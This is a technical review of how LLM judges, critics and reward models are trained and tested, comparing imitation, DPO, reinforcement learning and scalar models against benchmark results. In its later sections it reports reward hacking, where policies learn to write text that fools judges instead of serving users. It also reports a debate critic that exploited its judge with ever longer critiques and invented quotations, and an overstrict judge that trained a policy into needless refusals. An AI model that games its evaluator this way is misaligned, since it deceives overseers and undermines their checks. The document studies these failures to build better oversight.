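Supervised methods train a judge or critic on a fixed set of texts, which the developer can collect or sample in advance. In reinforcement learning, the model keeps writing new assessments throughout the run, which requires more software and tuning. How much accuracy reinforcement learning adds depends on which supervised method it replaces.

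### The supervised methods

The simplest option is a scalar reward model, trained with the Bradley–Terry loss on preferences or by regression on ratings. Unlike the other supervised methods, this one doesn't train the model to write.

**Imitation of written critiques.** People or a stronger model write a critique $y$ of each input $x$, and training minimises $-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$. Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained critics of summaries this way in 2022. The method needs no reward, but the loss gives every word of the critique equal weight, whether it identifies the decisive error or is filler.

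In rejection-sampling fine-tuning, the judge writes several assessments of each labelled pair, and the developer trains it to imitate the ones with correct verdicts. Because the judge wrote the samples itself, the first update is nearly the same as in reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. With those rewards, wrong assessments drop out of the basic policy gradient and correct ones become more likely. After that, reinforcement learning samples new assessments from the updated judge, while fine-tuning continues with the old ones.

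**DPO on good and bad assessments.** DPO also uses the assessments that rejection sampling throws away. Its loss comes from the exact solution of the KL-penalised problem. Solving that for the reward gives $R = \beta \log(\pi_\theta / \pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a constant that depends only on the input. Substituting this into the Bradley–Terry loss cancels the constant:

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

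For a judge, $y_w$ is an assessment with the correct verdict and $y_l$ is one with the wrong verdict on the same pair. At the start of training, both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of $y_w$ and halves that of $y_l$, with $\beta = 0.1$, the loss falls to 0.63. The loss depends only on how large one ratio is relative to the other, so it can also fall while $y_w$ becomes less likely, provided the probability of $y_l$ falls by a larger factor.

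### GenRM and the value of bad examples

*Generative Reward Models* (Mahan, Phung and colleagues, 2024) compared several of these methods before reinforcement learning became common for judges. The team trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 61,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a general chat dataset labeled by a language model, and tested it on other pairs from the same dataset.

The untrained model agreed with 67.8% of the labels. Several rounds of rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which used only the judge's good assessments, left agreement at 67.4%. DPO on both its good and bad assessments raised agreement to 73.9%, about the same as a scalar model trained on the same pairs. The improvement apparently came mostly from training on the contrast between good and bad assessments.

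The source of the assessments also mattered. When GPT-4 wrote all the examples to imitate, the judge scored 62.6%, worse than without training. When GPT-4 wrote only the first round of examples and the judge wrote the later ones, accuracy rose from 62.9% to 71.7%. Mahan and colleagues think that text unlike the model's own is harder to learn from. But when a 70-billion-parameter Llama model wrote the first examples, later rounds of self-training lowered accuracy on RewardBench from 77.1% to 63.4%.

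They also trained a version that writes no reasoning and learns only to predict the letter of the better answer. This is supervised training too, and it takes a single pass through the model, like a scalar score. If the model gives answer $y$ a probability $p$ of beating a reference answer, the developer can use

$$r(x,y) - r(x,y_{\text{ref}}) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

as a reward, so a probability of 0.8 becomes a score of 1.39. The verdict-only version matched the scalar model on UltraFeedback and scored 78.9% on RewardBench, compared with 81.9% for the DPO judge. However, the DPO judge's figure is a majority vote over 32 assessments, and voting added 3.8 points on that benchmark. With a single assessment, it would probably have done no better than the version that wrote nothing.

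### Comparisons with the same model and data

In *Think-J*, Huang, He and colleagues (2026) compared supervised training, DPO and reinforcement learning on the same preferences. They first selected 707 difficult and varied pairs and had DeepSeek-R1 write reasoning for them. Training an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to imitate this reasoning raised its RewardBench score from 68.8% to 76.5%. They then continued training on about 9,800 human preferences, mostly from *HelpSteer2-Preference*.

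For the DPO version, a helper model argued for the opposite of the judge's verdict. The argument for the correct verdict became the good example, and the other became the bad one. Every pair therefore yields training data, even one that the judge always gets right. But the helper is told which verdict to defend, so its text may contain the same shortcuts as DeepSeek-GRM's hinted assessments.

In each comparison in the table, the judges share a base model and, with the exceptions discussed below, the same preference data. "Imitation" covers both rejection-sampling fine-tuning and training on critiques written by people or other models.

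| Source | Base model | Test | Before training | Imitation | DPO | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahan and colleagues | Llama, 8B | UltraFeedback | 67.8 | 67.4 | 73.9 | – |
| Liu and colleagues | Gemma 2, 27B | Four benchmarks | 66.1 | 68.8 | – | 68.7 |
| Whitehouse and colleagues | Llama, 8B | PPE | 55.5 | – | 54.1 | 59.8 |
| Whitehouse and colleagues | Llama, 70B | PPE | 65.8 | – | 67.9 | 69.6 |
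| Huang and colleagues | Llama, 8B | RewardBench | 68.8 | 74.8 | 83.2 | 84.1 |
| Huang and colleagues | Qwen2.5, 7B | RewardBench | 77.4 | 79.8 | 83.3 | 85.3 |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen3, 4B | Seven benchmarks | 62.9 | 61.4 | 65.8 | 65.9 |
| Li and colleagues | Gemma 3, 12B | Seven benchmarks | 63.1 | 65.2 | 66.9 | 67.4 |

DPO beats imitation in all five rows that have both, by 1.7 to 8.4 points. Reinforcement learning beats DPO in all six rows that have both, but usually by two points or less. DPO therefore seems to provide much of the gain that developers get by moving from imitation to reinforcement learning.

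#### DeepSeek-GRM

Liu and colleagues had already fine-tuned the starting model in the Gemma 2 row on general instructions, but not on example assessments. From there, imitating example assessments and reinforcement learning helped equally, each on its own. Doing both reached 69.9%, so their gains partly overlap. A larger model had written the examples, whereas in reinforcement learning the judge learned only from its own attempts and the labels. This is a good result for reinforcement learning when a developer has no stronger model to copy.

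Comparing the stages of one judge's training shows how much an extra stage helps, but not whether reinforcement learning works better than supervised training. R1-Reward, for example, gained seven points from reinforcement learning, and more supervised training might have produced part of that gain.

#### J1 and EvalPlanner

J1 has the largest lead over DPO. Whitehouse and colleagues trained it on the same 22,000 synthetic pairs as EvalPlanner, an earlier judge from Meta trained with two rounds of DPO. EvalPlanner writes an evaluation plan and then carries it out.

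At 8 billion parameters, EvalPlanner scored much higher on RewardBench than the Llama model it started from (83.0% against 69.5%) but slightly lower on PPE. J1 improved on both benchmarks. The prompt doesn't explain J1's gain on PPE, because J1 still scored about 59% on each half of PPE when Whitehouse and colleagues gave it a prompt like EvalPlanner's that asked for a plan first. Training on both orders of each pair doesn't explain it either, because a version of J1 trained on one order did almost as well on PPE Correctness, the half with checkable answers.

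At 70 billion parameters, J1's lead over EvalPlanner shrinks to 1.7 points on PPE. EvalPlanner scores higher on RewardBench, 93.8% to 93.3%, but that difference is well within the benchmark's noise. PPE is the fairer test because Whitehouse and colleagues chose J1's checkpoints by their RewardBench accuracy. They don't compare how much compute the two judges used, so J1's advantage may partly reflect a longer or better-tuned run.

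#### The fairest comparison of DPO and GRPO

Li and colleagues ran DPO and GRPO only as baselines for EnGRICH, so they had no stake in which did better. Both methods used the same 60,000 pairs, with eight sampled assessments per pair, and made the same number of updates at the same learning rate. DPO trained on assessments that the untrained judge had all written beforehand, while GRPO had the judge write them as it learned.

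GRPO finished 0.1 points ahead of DPO with one base model and 0.6 points ahead with the other, but even this comparison isn't perfectly equal. DPO could use only pairs on which the judge had given both a correct and a wrong verdict. That left 24,729 pairs for Qwen3 and 18,900 for Gemma 3, which it repeated two or three times. DPO also trained on only two of the eight assessments per pair. GRPO could use all eight, though it too learned little when all the verdicts agreed.

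The better method varied by benchmark, which the averages don't show. GRPO was ahead on RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench by 1.8 to 2.8 points with both base models. DPO was ahead by 0.9 to 2.7 points on SCAN-HPD, which tests general human preferences, and on LitBench, which tests preferences between stories. Reinforcement learning may help more when an answer contains an error to find, since the judge can learn better ways to check during training. This is only a guess, though, because there was only one run per method.

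Imitation had much less data, because only 12,000 pairs came with human critiques. But RC-GRPO, which used the same critiques to reward the judge's reasons, beat imitation by about 4.5 points with Qwen3 and 1.4 with Gemma 3. This suggests that human critiques are more useful for scoring what a judge writes than as text for it to copy, perhaps partly because a one- or two-sentence critique leaves out the checking that led to it.

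#### Tuning and fresh samples in Think-J

Huang and colleagues compared several reward weights for GRPO on RewardBench, the benchmark they also use to report their results. For the Qwen model, the best setting scored 85.3% and another reasonable one scored 84.5%, so tuning on the test benchmark could account for some of GRPO's two-point lead.

They also tested how much DPO gains from new samples by having the updated judge write new assessments after each round for use in the next. On *HelpSteer2-Preference*, the Llama model scored 83.2%, 82.5% and 83.2% over three rounds, so the extra rounds did not help. On HH-RLHF, its score rose from 77.3% to 78.4% and then 78.9%, while reinforcement learning reached 81.1%. HH-RLHF has noisier labels, and a judge that keeps sampling may be less likely to memorise a few bad examples.

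On *HelpSteer2-Preference*, adding an imitation term to the DPO loss helped more than extra rounds did. The term, $-\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$, counters the drift described above. It raised accuracy from 81.2% to 83.2% for Llama and from 82.5% to 83.3% for Qwen.

Reinforcement learning can also make a judge worse. With PPO, the Llama judge ended at 73.2%, below the 76.5% it had reached by imitating 707 examples. Huang and colleagues blame the value network, but R-Align trained its judge successfully with PPO, so poor settings could also be the cause. Reinforce++, which has no value network, did about as well as GRPO (84.0% and 84.5%).

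### Scalar or generative

A developer who needs only a score can skip written assessments altogether. Liu and colleagues trained a scalar model and a version of the critique-writing reward model CLoud on the data they used for DeepSeek-GRM, as far as each design allowed:

| Model | RewardBench | PPE Preference | PPE Correctness | RMB | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar | 81.7 | 68.3 | 66.7 | 57.9 | 68.6 |
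| CLoud | 82.0 | 67.1 | 62.4 | 63.4 | 68.7 |
| DeepSeek-GRM | 86.0 | 64.7 | 59.8 | 69.0 | 69.9 |

The generative judge has the best average, but without RMB the scalar model would be two points ahead. The scalar model's lead on PPE Correctness is surprising, since writing out reasoning should help most when a judge can work out the answer. DeepSeek-GRM often couldn't work it out. On the same benchmark, J1 scored 72.9% with 70 billion parameters but only 59.2% with 8 billion, below the 61.2% scored by ArmoRM, a public scalar model also with 8 billion parameters. Reasoning seems to help on such questions once the judge is strong enough to solve them.

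The base model also affects how the two methods compare. In Huang and colleagues' tests on *HelpSteer2-Preference*, the scalar model scored 83.9% and the GRPO judge 84.1% when both started from Llama, but 77.3% and 85.3% when both started from Qwen. A developer who tests only one base model could therefore find either almost no difference between the methods or a gap of eight points.

#### Transfer to new domains

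Scalar models have done worst on material unlike their training data. Mahan and colleagues trained several models on UltraInteract, which covers maths, code and logic. On other pairs from that dataset, the scalar model scored about 94% and the DPO judge 90.2%. RewardBench's reasoning questions cover similar subjects but come from other sources. On these, the scalar model scored below 50%, the untrained judge 76.6% and the DPO judge 87.2%. The scalar model had presumably learned features that separated good and bad answers only in UltraInteract. The DPO judge's lead is too large to be due only to its use of 32 votes.

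Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models*, found a smaller advantage with their own hybrid, Critic-RM. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model writes ten critiques of each answer, each with a score from 1 to 10. The researchers keep a pair only if the preferred answer has the higher average score, and then have the model summarise the critiques or select the best two. Training combines two losses:

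$$L = \lambda\, \ell_{\text{critique}} + (1-\lambda)\, \ell_{\text{reward}}$$

Here $\ell_{\text{critique}}$ is the imitation loss for the critiques, and $\ell_{\text{reward}}$ is the Bradley–Terry loss for a score calculated from the answer and its critique. The weight $\lambda$ is 1 for the first pass through the data and falls to 0.1 during the second. The model therefore learns to write critiques before it learns to score answers. This order suits the two tasks because scoring overfits after more than about one pass.

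Critic-RM scored 89.6% on RewardBench with summaries and 90.5% with selected critiques, compared with 86.4% for a scalar model. On CrossEval, a benchmark outside its training data, the two versions of Critic-RM averaged 73.0% and 74.7%, and the scalar model averaged 70.1%. The same Llama model scored 71.8% on CrossEval without any training, so scalar training made it slightly worse on that benchmark. Filtering may explain some of Critic-RM's gain, since it also removes pairs with doubtful labels. Accuracy fell when the researchers left it out.

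#### Noisy labels

Huang and colleagues used a separate reward model to score both answers in each HH-RLHF pair, split the pairs into four groups by the gap between the two scores, and trained a scalar model and a generative judge on each group. On the two groups with the best labels, the scalar model did as well as the judge or better. On the other two, its accuracy dropped sharply, even below chance, while the judge's stayed fairly stable.

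A model that scores below chance has learned to prefer the worse answer. The scalar model had probably fitted its labels closely, while the judge had kept more of the base model's preferences. This protects the judge from mistakes in the labels, but it would be a disadvantage if the labels recorded a real preference that the base model lacked, such as a company's unusual house style.

#### Scale and cost

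More data can make up for some of the scalar models' weaknesses. The scalar models in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), trained on 26 million selected pairs, beat generative reward models across seven benchmarks. But in the March 2026 comparison, Mix-GRM scored ten points higher than a scalar Skywork model on RM-Bench. Because the models were trained on different data, neither result shows which design is better in itself.

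Scalar models take far less compute to run. A scalar model reads the question and answer in one pass and returns a number. J1's pairwise assessments average about 500 tokens, and each token normally needs another pass. Yu and colleagues list the extra time needed to generate text as a limitation of Critic-RM. ArmoRM averaged 69.2% on the four benchmarks in the table above, less than a point below DeepSeek-GRM, which has more than three times as many parameters and also has to generate text.

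### Which method suits which task

A scalar model is the best choice when a developer has plenty of preference labels for the kind of text the model will score and needs to score millions of outputs. It is risky for new domains or when the dataset is small and noisy. A language model trained to give only a verdict takes about as little compute to run, but results vary widely. In Huang and colleagues' tests, this approach reached 83.5% with Qwen and 54.6% with Llama.

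Imitation works well as a first stage, because a few hundred good examples can teach a model the format and a way of reasoning. It makes sense as the only stage mainly when the critiques themselves are the product and people have already written good ones. The risk is that the model also copies people's weaknesses, as NVIDIA's critic did when it picked up its human critics' habit of not suggesting improvements.

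For a judge with labelled pairs, DPO is a sensible next step. The developer can sample the judge's assessments once, inspect them, and repeat the training under different settings with little compute. It seems worth adding an imitation term to the loss. If the judge writes both the good and the bad examples, DPO needs pairs that the judge sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong.

Reinforcement learning is worth trying after DPO if one or two points of accuracy would justify the extra work, or if the DPO judge does badly on new material, as EvalPlanner did at 8 billion parameters. It is also easier to use when the reward has several parts, such as a correct verdict, sound reasons and consistency when the order of the responses is swapped, because DPO would first have to combine them into a single preference between two assessments.

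The choice is less clear for a critic trained on human ratings of critiques, since all the comparisons in the table concern judges. CriticGPT's contractors ranked four critiques of each answer, and those rankings could have trained a critic directly through DPO, without a reward model or PPO. McAleese and colleagues compared their critic with ChatGPT but not with one trained with DPO. CTRL's critic solved more problems after reinforcement learning than after imitation alone, but its reward came from running programs rather than from human ratings. A developer with a few thousand rated critiques should therefore train a DPO critic first and ask people to compare its critiques with those of any critic trained by reinforcement learning.

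## Testing whether the model can guide people and train other models

Most of the accuracy figures in earlier sections come from fixed sets of answers. A judge that supplies rewards has a harder task, because the policy keeps changing its answers to raise its score. Suppose a judge overrates an odd kind of bad answer that makes up one in a thousand ordinary answers. A policy trained against that judge could learn to write only answers of that kind. A benchmark of 3,000 pairs would barely reveal the flaw, because it would contain about six such answers, which would lower the judge's accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points.

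Critics have a similar problem, because raters may like a critique that doesn't help anyone judge the answer. A convincing false claim can also make a reviewer's judgement worse. The only way to find out whether a critic helps people judge answers is to watch them use it.

### Reviewers working with CriticGPT

McAleese and colleagues gave some contractors a review form that already contained CriticGPT's comments. The contractors could keep, edit or delete them and add their own. Other contractors reviewed code without help. Contractors from the same pool then compared the reviews blind, and nobody rated their own.

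On code with naturally occurring bugs, raters preferred reviews people wrote with CriticGPT's help to reviews written without it in 60.4% of comparisons. The 95% confidence interval is roughly 56% to 65%, so the preference is unlikely to be due to chance. The assisted reviews were much more comprehensive. They contained fewer false claims and nitpicks than CriticGPT's own critiques, but more than the reviews people wrote alone.

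People mainly helped by removing bad comments. They often deleted CriticGPT's comments but seldom added any, and the assisted reviews were no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's own. CriticGPT alone beat unassisted people about as often as the team did (62.8%). A developer who only wants to find the most bugs could therefore leave the person out. A person is worth including when a false claim would do real damage, for example by putting a wrong label into the training data.

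Comparing people with and without AI help can make a human-AI team look more useful than it is. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) studied ways to combine human and AI ratings of whether AI-written sentences are factually accurate, and its AI rater was more accurate than a typical human rater. In such a case, the team has to be more accurate than both the person alone and the AI alone.

### The audit of "flawless" answers

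McAleese and colleagues also ran a critic on ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated "flawless". Most of these answers weren't code, so the task was unlike the critic's training. When the critic alleged a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor said the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate exercise without critiques, second contractors gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers.

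The comparison changes both which answers were rechecked and whether the contractor saw a critique. The 24% comes only from answers in which the critic flagged a problem, while the 6% comes from "flawless" answers in general. Suppose the critic had flagged a quarter of the answers, including every one that a second contractor would have marked down anyway. The rate among the flagged answers would then be 24% even if nobody had seen a critique. The critic would still have been useful for choosing what to recheck, but its explanations would have contributed nothing.

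The audit also had no independent record of which answers were actually bad. Some contractors may have accepted a false allegation because it sounded plausible. A cleaner experiment would take only the answers in which the critic alleged a problem, show the critique to a random half of the reviewers, and have experts settle the disagreements. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes a study closer to this design. Two groups searched online to check long answers from GPT-4, and only one group also received GPT-4's guidance on how to check.

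### No clear benefit on hard competition code

In another experiment, McAleese and colleagues collected pairs of solutions to hard programming problems. One solution in each pair passed all the tests and the other failed, so the researchers knew the right answer. Contractors had 20 minutes to decide which solution had passed, without running the code. Some of them saw a critique of each solution.

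The critiques produced an improvement too small to distinguish from chance. The researchers suspect an imbalance in computing, because they sampled ChatGPT many times to get solutions that were hard to tell apart but gave the critic only one attempt at each. They also used an early critic without the search that CriticGPT later used, so the finished system might have done better. Still, the one experiment in which the critic didn't clearly help was also the only one that directly measured whether people reached the right decision.

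None of these experiments tested the final goal, a better assistant. McAleese and colleagues assumed that catching more bugs leads to better labels and so to better policies, but they pointed out that a critic could instead replace people's scattered errors with consistent ones, which a policy can learn to exploit.

### Policies trained against reasoning judges

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested what happens when judges train policies. GPT-OSS-120B acted as the reference judge in place of human raters. It scored answers from 0 to 9, and the researchers trained smaller Qwen3 judges to reproduce its scores. It later scored the finished policies too. They trained two kinds of judge:

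- Score-only judges, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, learned by supervised training to output the score directly.
- Reasoning judges, with up to 8 billion parameters, first learned to imitate the reference judge's written reasoning. They then trained with GRPO, with a reward of −1 for an invalid score and otherwise

$$R = 1 - \frac{(\hat{s} - s)^2}{81}$$

where $\hat{s}$ is the judge's score and $s$ the reference judge's. A score that is off by three points still earns 0.89. GRPO helped mainly by cutting malformed outputs from 5–10% to under 1%.

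Each judge then supplied the reward for training three policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters, for up to 1,200 steps. Most policies ended with nearly the maximum score from the judge that trained them. The reference judge's scores followed two quite different patterns. The table gives each judge's agreement with the reference judge on a fixed test set, where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance:

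| Judge that supplied the reward | Agreement | Reference judge's scores for the policies |
|---|---|---|
| Score only, 14B | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
| Score only, 14B, with criteria written by the reference judge | 89.7 | Similar decline |
| Reasoning, 8B, GRPO without imitation | 86.0 | Similar decline |
| Reasoning, 4B, imitation then GRPO | 85.9 | Rose, sharply after 700 to 1,000 steps |
| Reasoning, 8B, imitation then GRPO | 89.3 | Rose, sharply after 700 to 1,000 steps |

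Agreement on the fixed test set predicted these outcomes poorly. The judge with the highest agreement produced policies that declined, and two judges with almost equal agreement (86.0 and 85.9) had opposite results. Larger score-only judges delayed the decline but didn't prevent it. A KL penalty didn't prevent it either.

Liu and colleagues found that a Llama policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge had raised its scores by learning to write text that fooled judges instead of doing what users asked. The pattern was consistent across the 100 or so outputs they checked. The reference judge still gave these outputs high scores after the researchers rewrote its instructions to warn against the pattern. GPT-4.1, which was not used in training, also scored the 8-billion-parameter policy highly. It gave the policy 89.6% on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, a chat benchmark,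 which was higher than Gemini 2.5's score.

The experiment therefore doesn't show that reasoning judges train better policies. One explanation is that a judge that imitates the reference judge's reasoning also acquires its weaknesses, so a policy that learns to fool one can fool both. This would explain why the reasoning judge trained without imitation gave such different results. Either way, a person who read twenty of these outputs would have seen the problem, but a second AI judge is not a reliable check on the first, even if it is larger or comes from another family.

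### Training an opponent for the policy

A judge may be harder to fool if another model points out flaws in the answer. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a model supplies the reward instead of people. The researchers trained a policy from the Gemini 2.5 Flash family on maths problems, using the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, with its weights fixed, as the judge. Neither kind of judge-based training used the answer key, so the researchers could use it to measure how often the judge was wrong.

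In ordinary training, the judge read each solution and voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. The share of favourable votes, $r$, was the policy's reward. In debate training, the same policy also acted as a critic that argued against the solution before the judge voted. The critic's reward was $1 - r$, the share of votes against the solution.

The researchers tracked the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient:

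$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

$TP$ and $FN$ count the correct solutions that the judge accepts and rejects, and $FP$ and $TN$ count the wrong solutions that it accepts and rejects. An MCC of 1 means perfect judgement and 0 means no better than chance. Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are correct, and the judge accepts 65 of these and 5 of the wrong ones. Its accuracy is 90% and its MCC is 0.76. If the policy learns to write so convincingly that the judge accepts every correct solution and 25 of the 30 wrong ones, accuracy falls only to 75%, but the MCC falls to 0.35.

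During ordinary training, the judge's MCC fell steadily. The policy's reward kept rising, but its real accuracy peaked early and then declined. With debate, the MCC held steady for much longer and the policy stayed near its peak. Accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7% with debate and 72.6% without, compared with 77.3% for a policy trained on the answer key, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. The stability matters more than the two extra points, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

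Some of that stability may come from slower learning. Debate ran at a quarter of the learning rate, and only half of each batch trained the policy to write solutions. Slower learning would delay the decline, but it wouldn't obviously produce a higher peak.

The opponent also learned to exploit the judge. In early runs without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won almost every time, whether or not the solution was correct. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle error. With an even weaker judge, the opponent often invented quotations and errors. Yet this judge's MCC was more stable with the opponent than without it, and most stable when the policy could also reply.

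In preliminary runs, training with a fixed critic did no better than ordinary training, so the critic apparently has to keep learning alongside the policy. This is the least encouraging result for anyone hoping to place a finished critic such as CriticGPT beside a judge. Kenton and colleagues also used the answer key to reward a critic for convincing the judge of the truth, but the critic improved only slowly. Maths may also be an easy case, since a judge can check a disputed step more readily than a disputed opinion.

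### How well benchmark scores predict the policy

The collapse under RRM-32B, described earlier, showed that two judges with similar benchmark scores can produce very different policies. Lai and colleagues also trained policies with six other judges. The policy scored an average of 53.9 on eight benchmarks before this training:

| Judge | RewardBench 2 accuracy | Correct with sound reasons | Policy's average score |
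|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no extra training | 82.7 | 62.4 | 58.1 |
| 8B, trained on verdicts | 89.2 | 66.1 | 57.6 |
| 8B, trained with R-Align | 89.8 | 70.3 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-14B, no extra training | 87.9 | 70.2 | 59.1 |
| 14B, trained on verdicts | 88.1 | 62.5 | 59.4 |
| 14B, trained with R-Align | 92.0 | 78.5 | 61.7 |

Training the 8-billion-parameter judge on verdicts raised its accuracy by 6.5 points, but the policy it trained was slightly worse.

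Lai and colleagues report how closely judges' scores on three benchmarks correlate with policy quality. The correlations are 0.22 to 0.38 for accuracy, and 0.92 to 0.96 when a verdict counts only if its reasons are also sound. This difference depends heavily on one judge, RRM-32B. For the six judges in the table, the correlations on RewardBench 2 are 0.66 for accuracy and 0.81 when the reasons must also be sound. Checking the reasons still looks worthwhile, but with so few judges the size of its advantage is very uncertain.

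In a larger comparison, *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) used 13 reward models to train four language models, three times each, and treated another reward model's scores as the ground truth. A reward model's accuracy at ranking answers correlated only weakly with how much the language model improved, and in some settings the correlation was negative.

Part of the reason is that some errors don't matter. If a policy's answers average 5 out of 10, a reward model that ranks a 2 above a 3 does no harm, because training makes both less likely. Shang and colleagues therefore stopped counting a wrong ranking as an error when the worse answer still scored below the policy's average. The correlation usually improved but stayed below 0.4.

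Other errors can even help. In a simplified model in which each answer is learned separately, training pushes up the log-probability score (the logit) of answer $y$ at the rate

$$\pi_\theta(y)\,\big(R(y) - \bar{R}\big)$$

where $\bar{R}$ is the policy's average reward. Suppose the best answer earns 1 and has a probability of 0.1%, a mediocre one earns 0.8 and has a probability of 10%, and all the others earn −1. The average is −0.82, so the mediocre answer's score initially grows 89 times as fast as the best one's. The policy can settle on the mediocre answer and stay there for a very long time. A reward model that wrongly gave the mediocre answer −1 would avoid this.

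A reward model's usefulness depends on what the policy already tends to write, so no single benchmark score can predict it for every policy.

The form of the reward matters too. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares judges that mark each checklist item true or false with judges that rate it from 0 to 10. With GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, the 0–10 ratings were less accurate in all four settings but produced the better policy in seven of eight comparisons. They also produced fewer tied rewards, which leaves GRPO more to learn from. But across both judges tested, the ratings produced the better policy in only 10 of 16 comparisons, and at least that many would occur by chance about 23% of the time.

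Large differences in a judge's accuracy do seem to carry over to the policy trained with it. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a small classifier to read a 1.7-billion-parameter model's internal representations. It scored 0.835 against GPT-4o's labels, while an 8-billion-parameter judge that wrote its verdicts scored 0.609. The policy trained with the classifier reached 0.643, and the one trained with the larger judge reached 0.594. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) compared 12 combinations of policy and judge and found that policies fooled the more accurate judges less deeply. The correlation was −0.69, though the confidence interval is wide, from −0.94 to −0.14.

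Reward model benchmarks predict how well a reward model will do in best-of-n selection better than they predict how well it will train a policy. In best-of-n, the policy writes several answers and the reward model picks one. Lai and colleagues note that RewardBench 2's developers found that its scores correlated strongly with best-of-n results but much less reliably with the results of policy training. *PRMB* (2026) tested best-of-n on counselling conversations and found correlations of 0.70 for its own benchmark and 0.63 for RewardBench 2. It measured quality by similarity to a counsellor's reply, which is a rough substitute for asking people.

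### A sequence of tests

Each test below costs more than the one before, so a developer can reject a poor judge early.

The test should use new data, with prompts from the intended use, answers from the policy that the judge will train, and labels from people. It should measure accuracy for each kind of question, because an average can hide a serious gap. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". One strict judge rejected 11 of 12 correct training answers about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. The policy then refused 98% of the new questions of this kind that it had previously answered correctly. Its overall accuracy and refusal rate didn't reveal this, and replacing the judge with a majority vote of five judges didn't solve the problem.

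The next test for a pairwise judge is to run it on every pair in both orders and count how often the verdict flips. For a single-score judge, the test is to count ties among several answers to the same prompt.

The third test is best-of-$n$ selection. The judge picks the best of 4, 16 and 64 answers to each of a few hundred prompts, and people compare each pick with a randomly chosen answer. The warning sign is human preference for the picks falling as $n$ grows while the judge's scores keep rising. Passing is only mildly reassuring, because picking the best of $n$ answers can make any particular answer at most $n$ times as likely, whereas policy training can turn a one-in-a-million answer into the usual one.

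If a judge passes, developers should then use it to train a policy in a short run. If some prompts have checkable answers, they should train a second policy on those answers with the same settings, which helps show whether the judge is causing any failure. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, training with judges didn't detectably improve accuracy on new questions. Training on the correct answers did improve it for one policy, which suggests the judge was the problem. Neither method worked for a smaller policy, so the judge may not have been the problem there. Someone should also read a few dozen outputs from each checkpoint. A short run can still miss late failures, since the sharp change in Liu and colleagues' policies came only after 700 steps or more, so developers should repeat these checks during the full run.

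Finally, people who didn't label the judge's training data should compare answers from before and after the policy run, without knowing which is which and with enough time to check them.

For a critic, this last test should measure people's decisions. Reviewers should be randomly assigned to work with or without the critic on answers whose correctness is already known, and the critic should also be scored alone. The answers should include sound ones about which the critic makes a false claim, to measure how often reviewers wrongly reject them. If reviewers are right 60% of the time without the critic and 70% with it, an experiment needs about 350 independent judgements in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.
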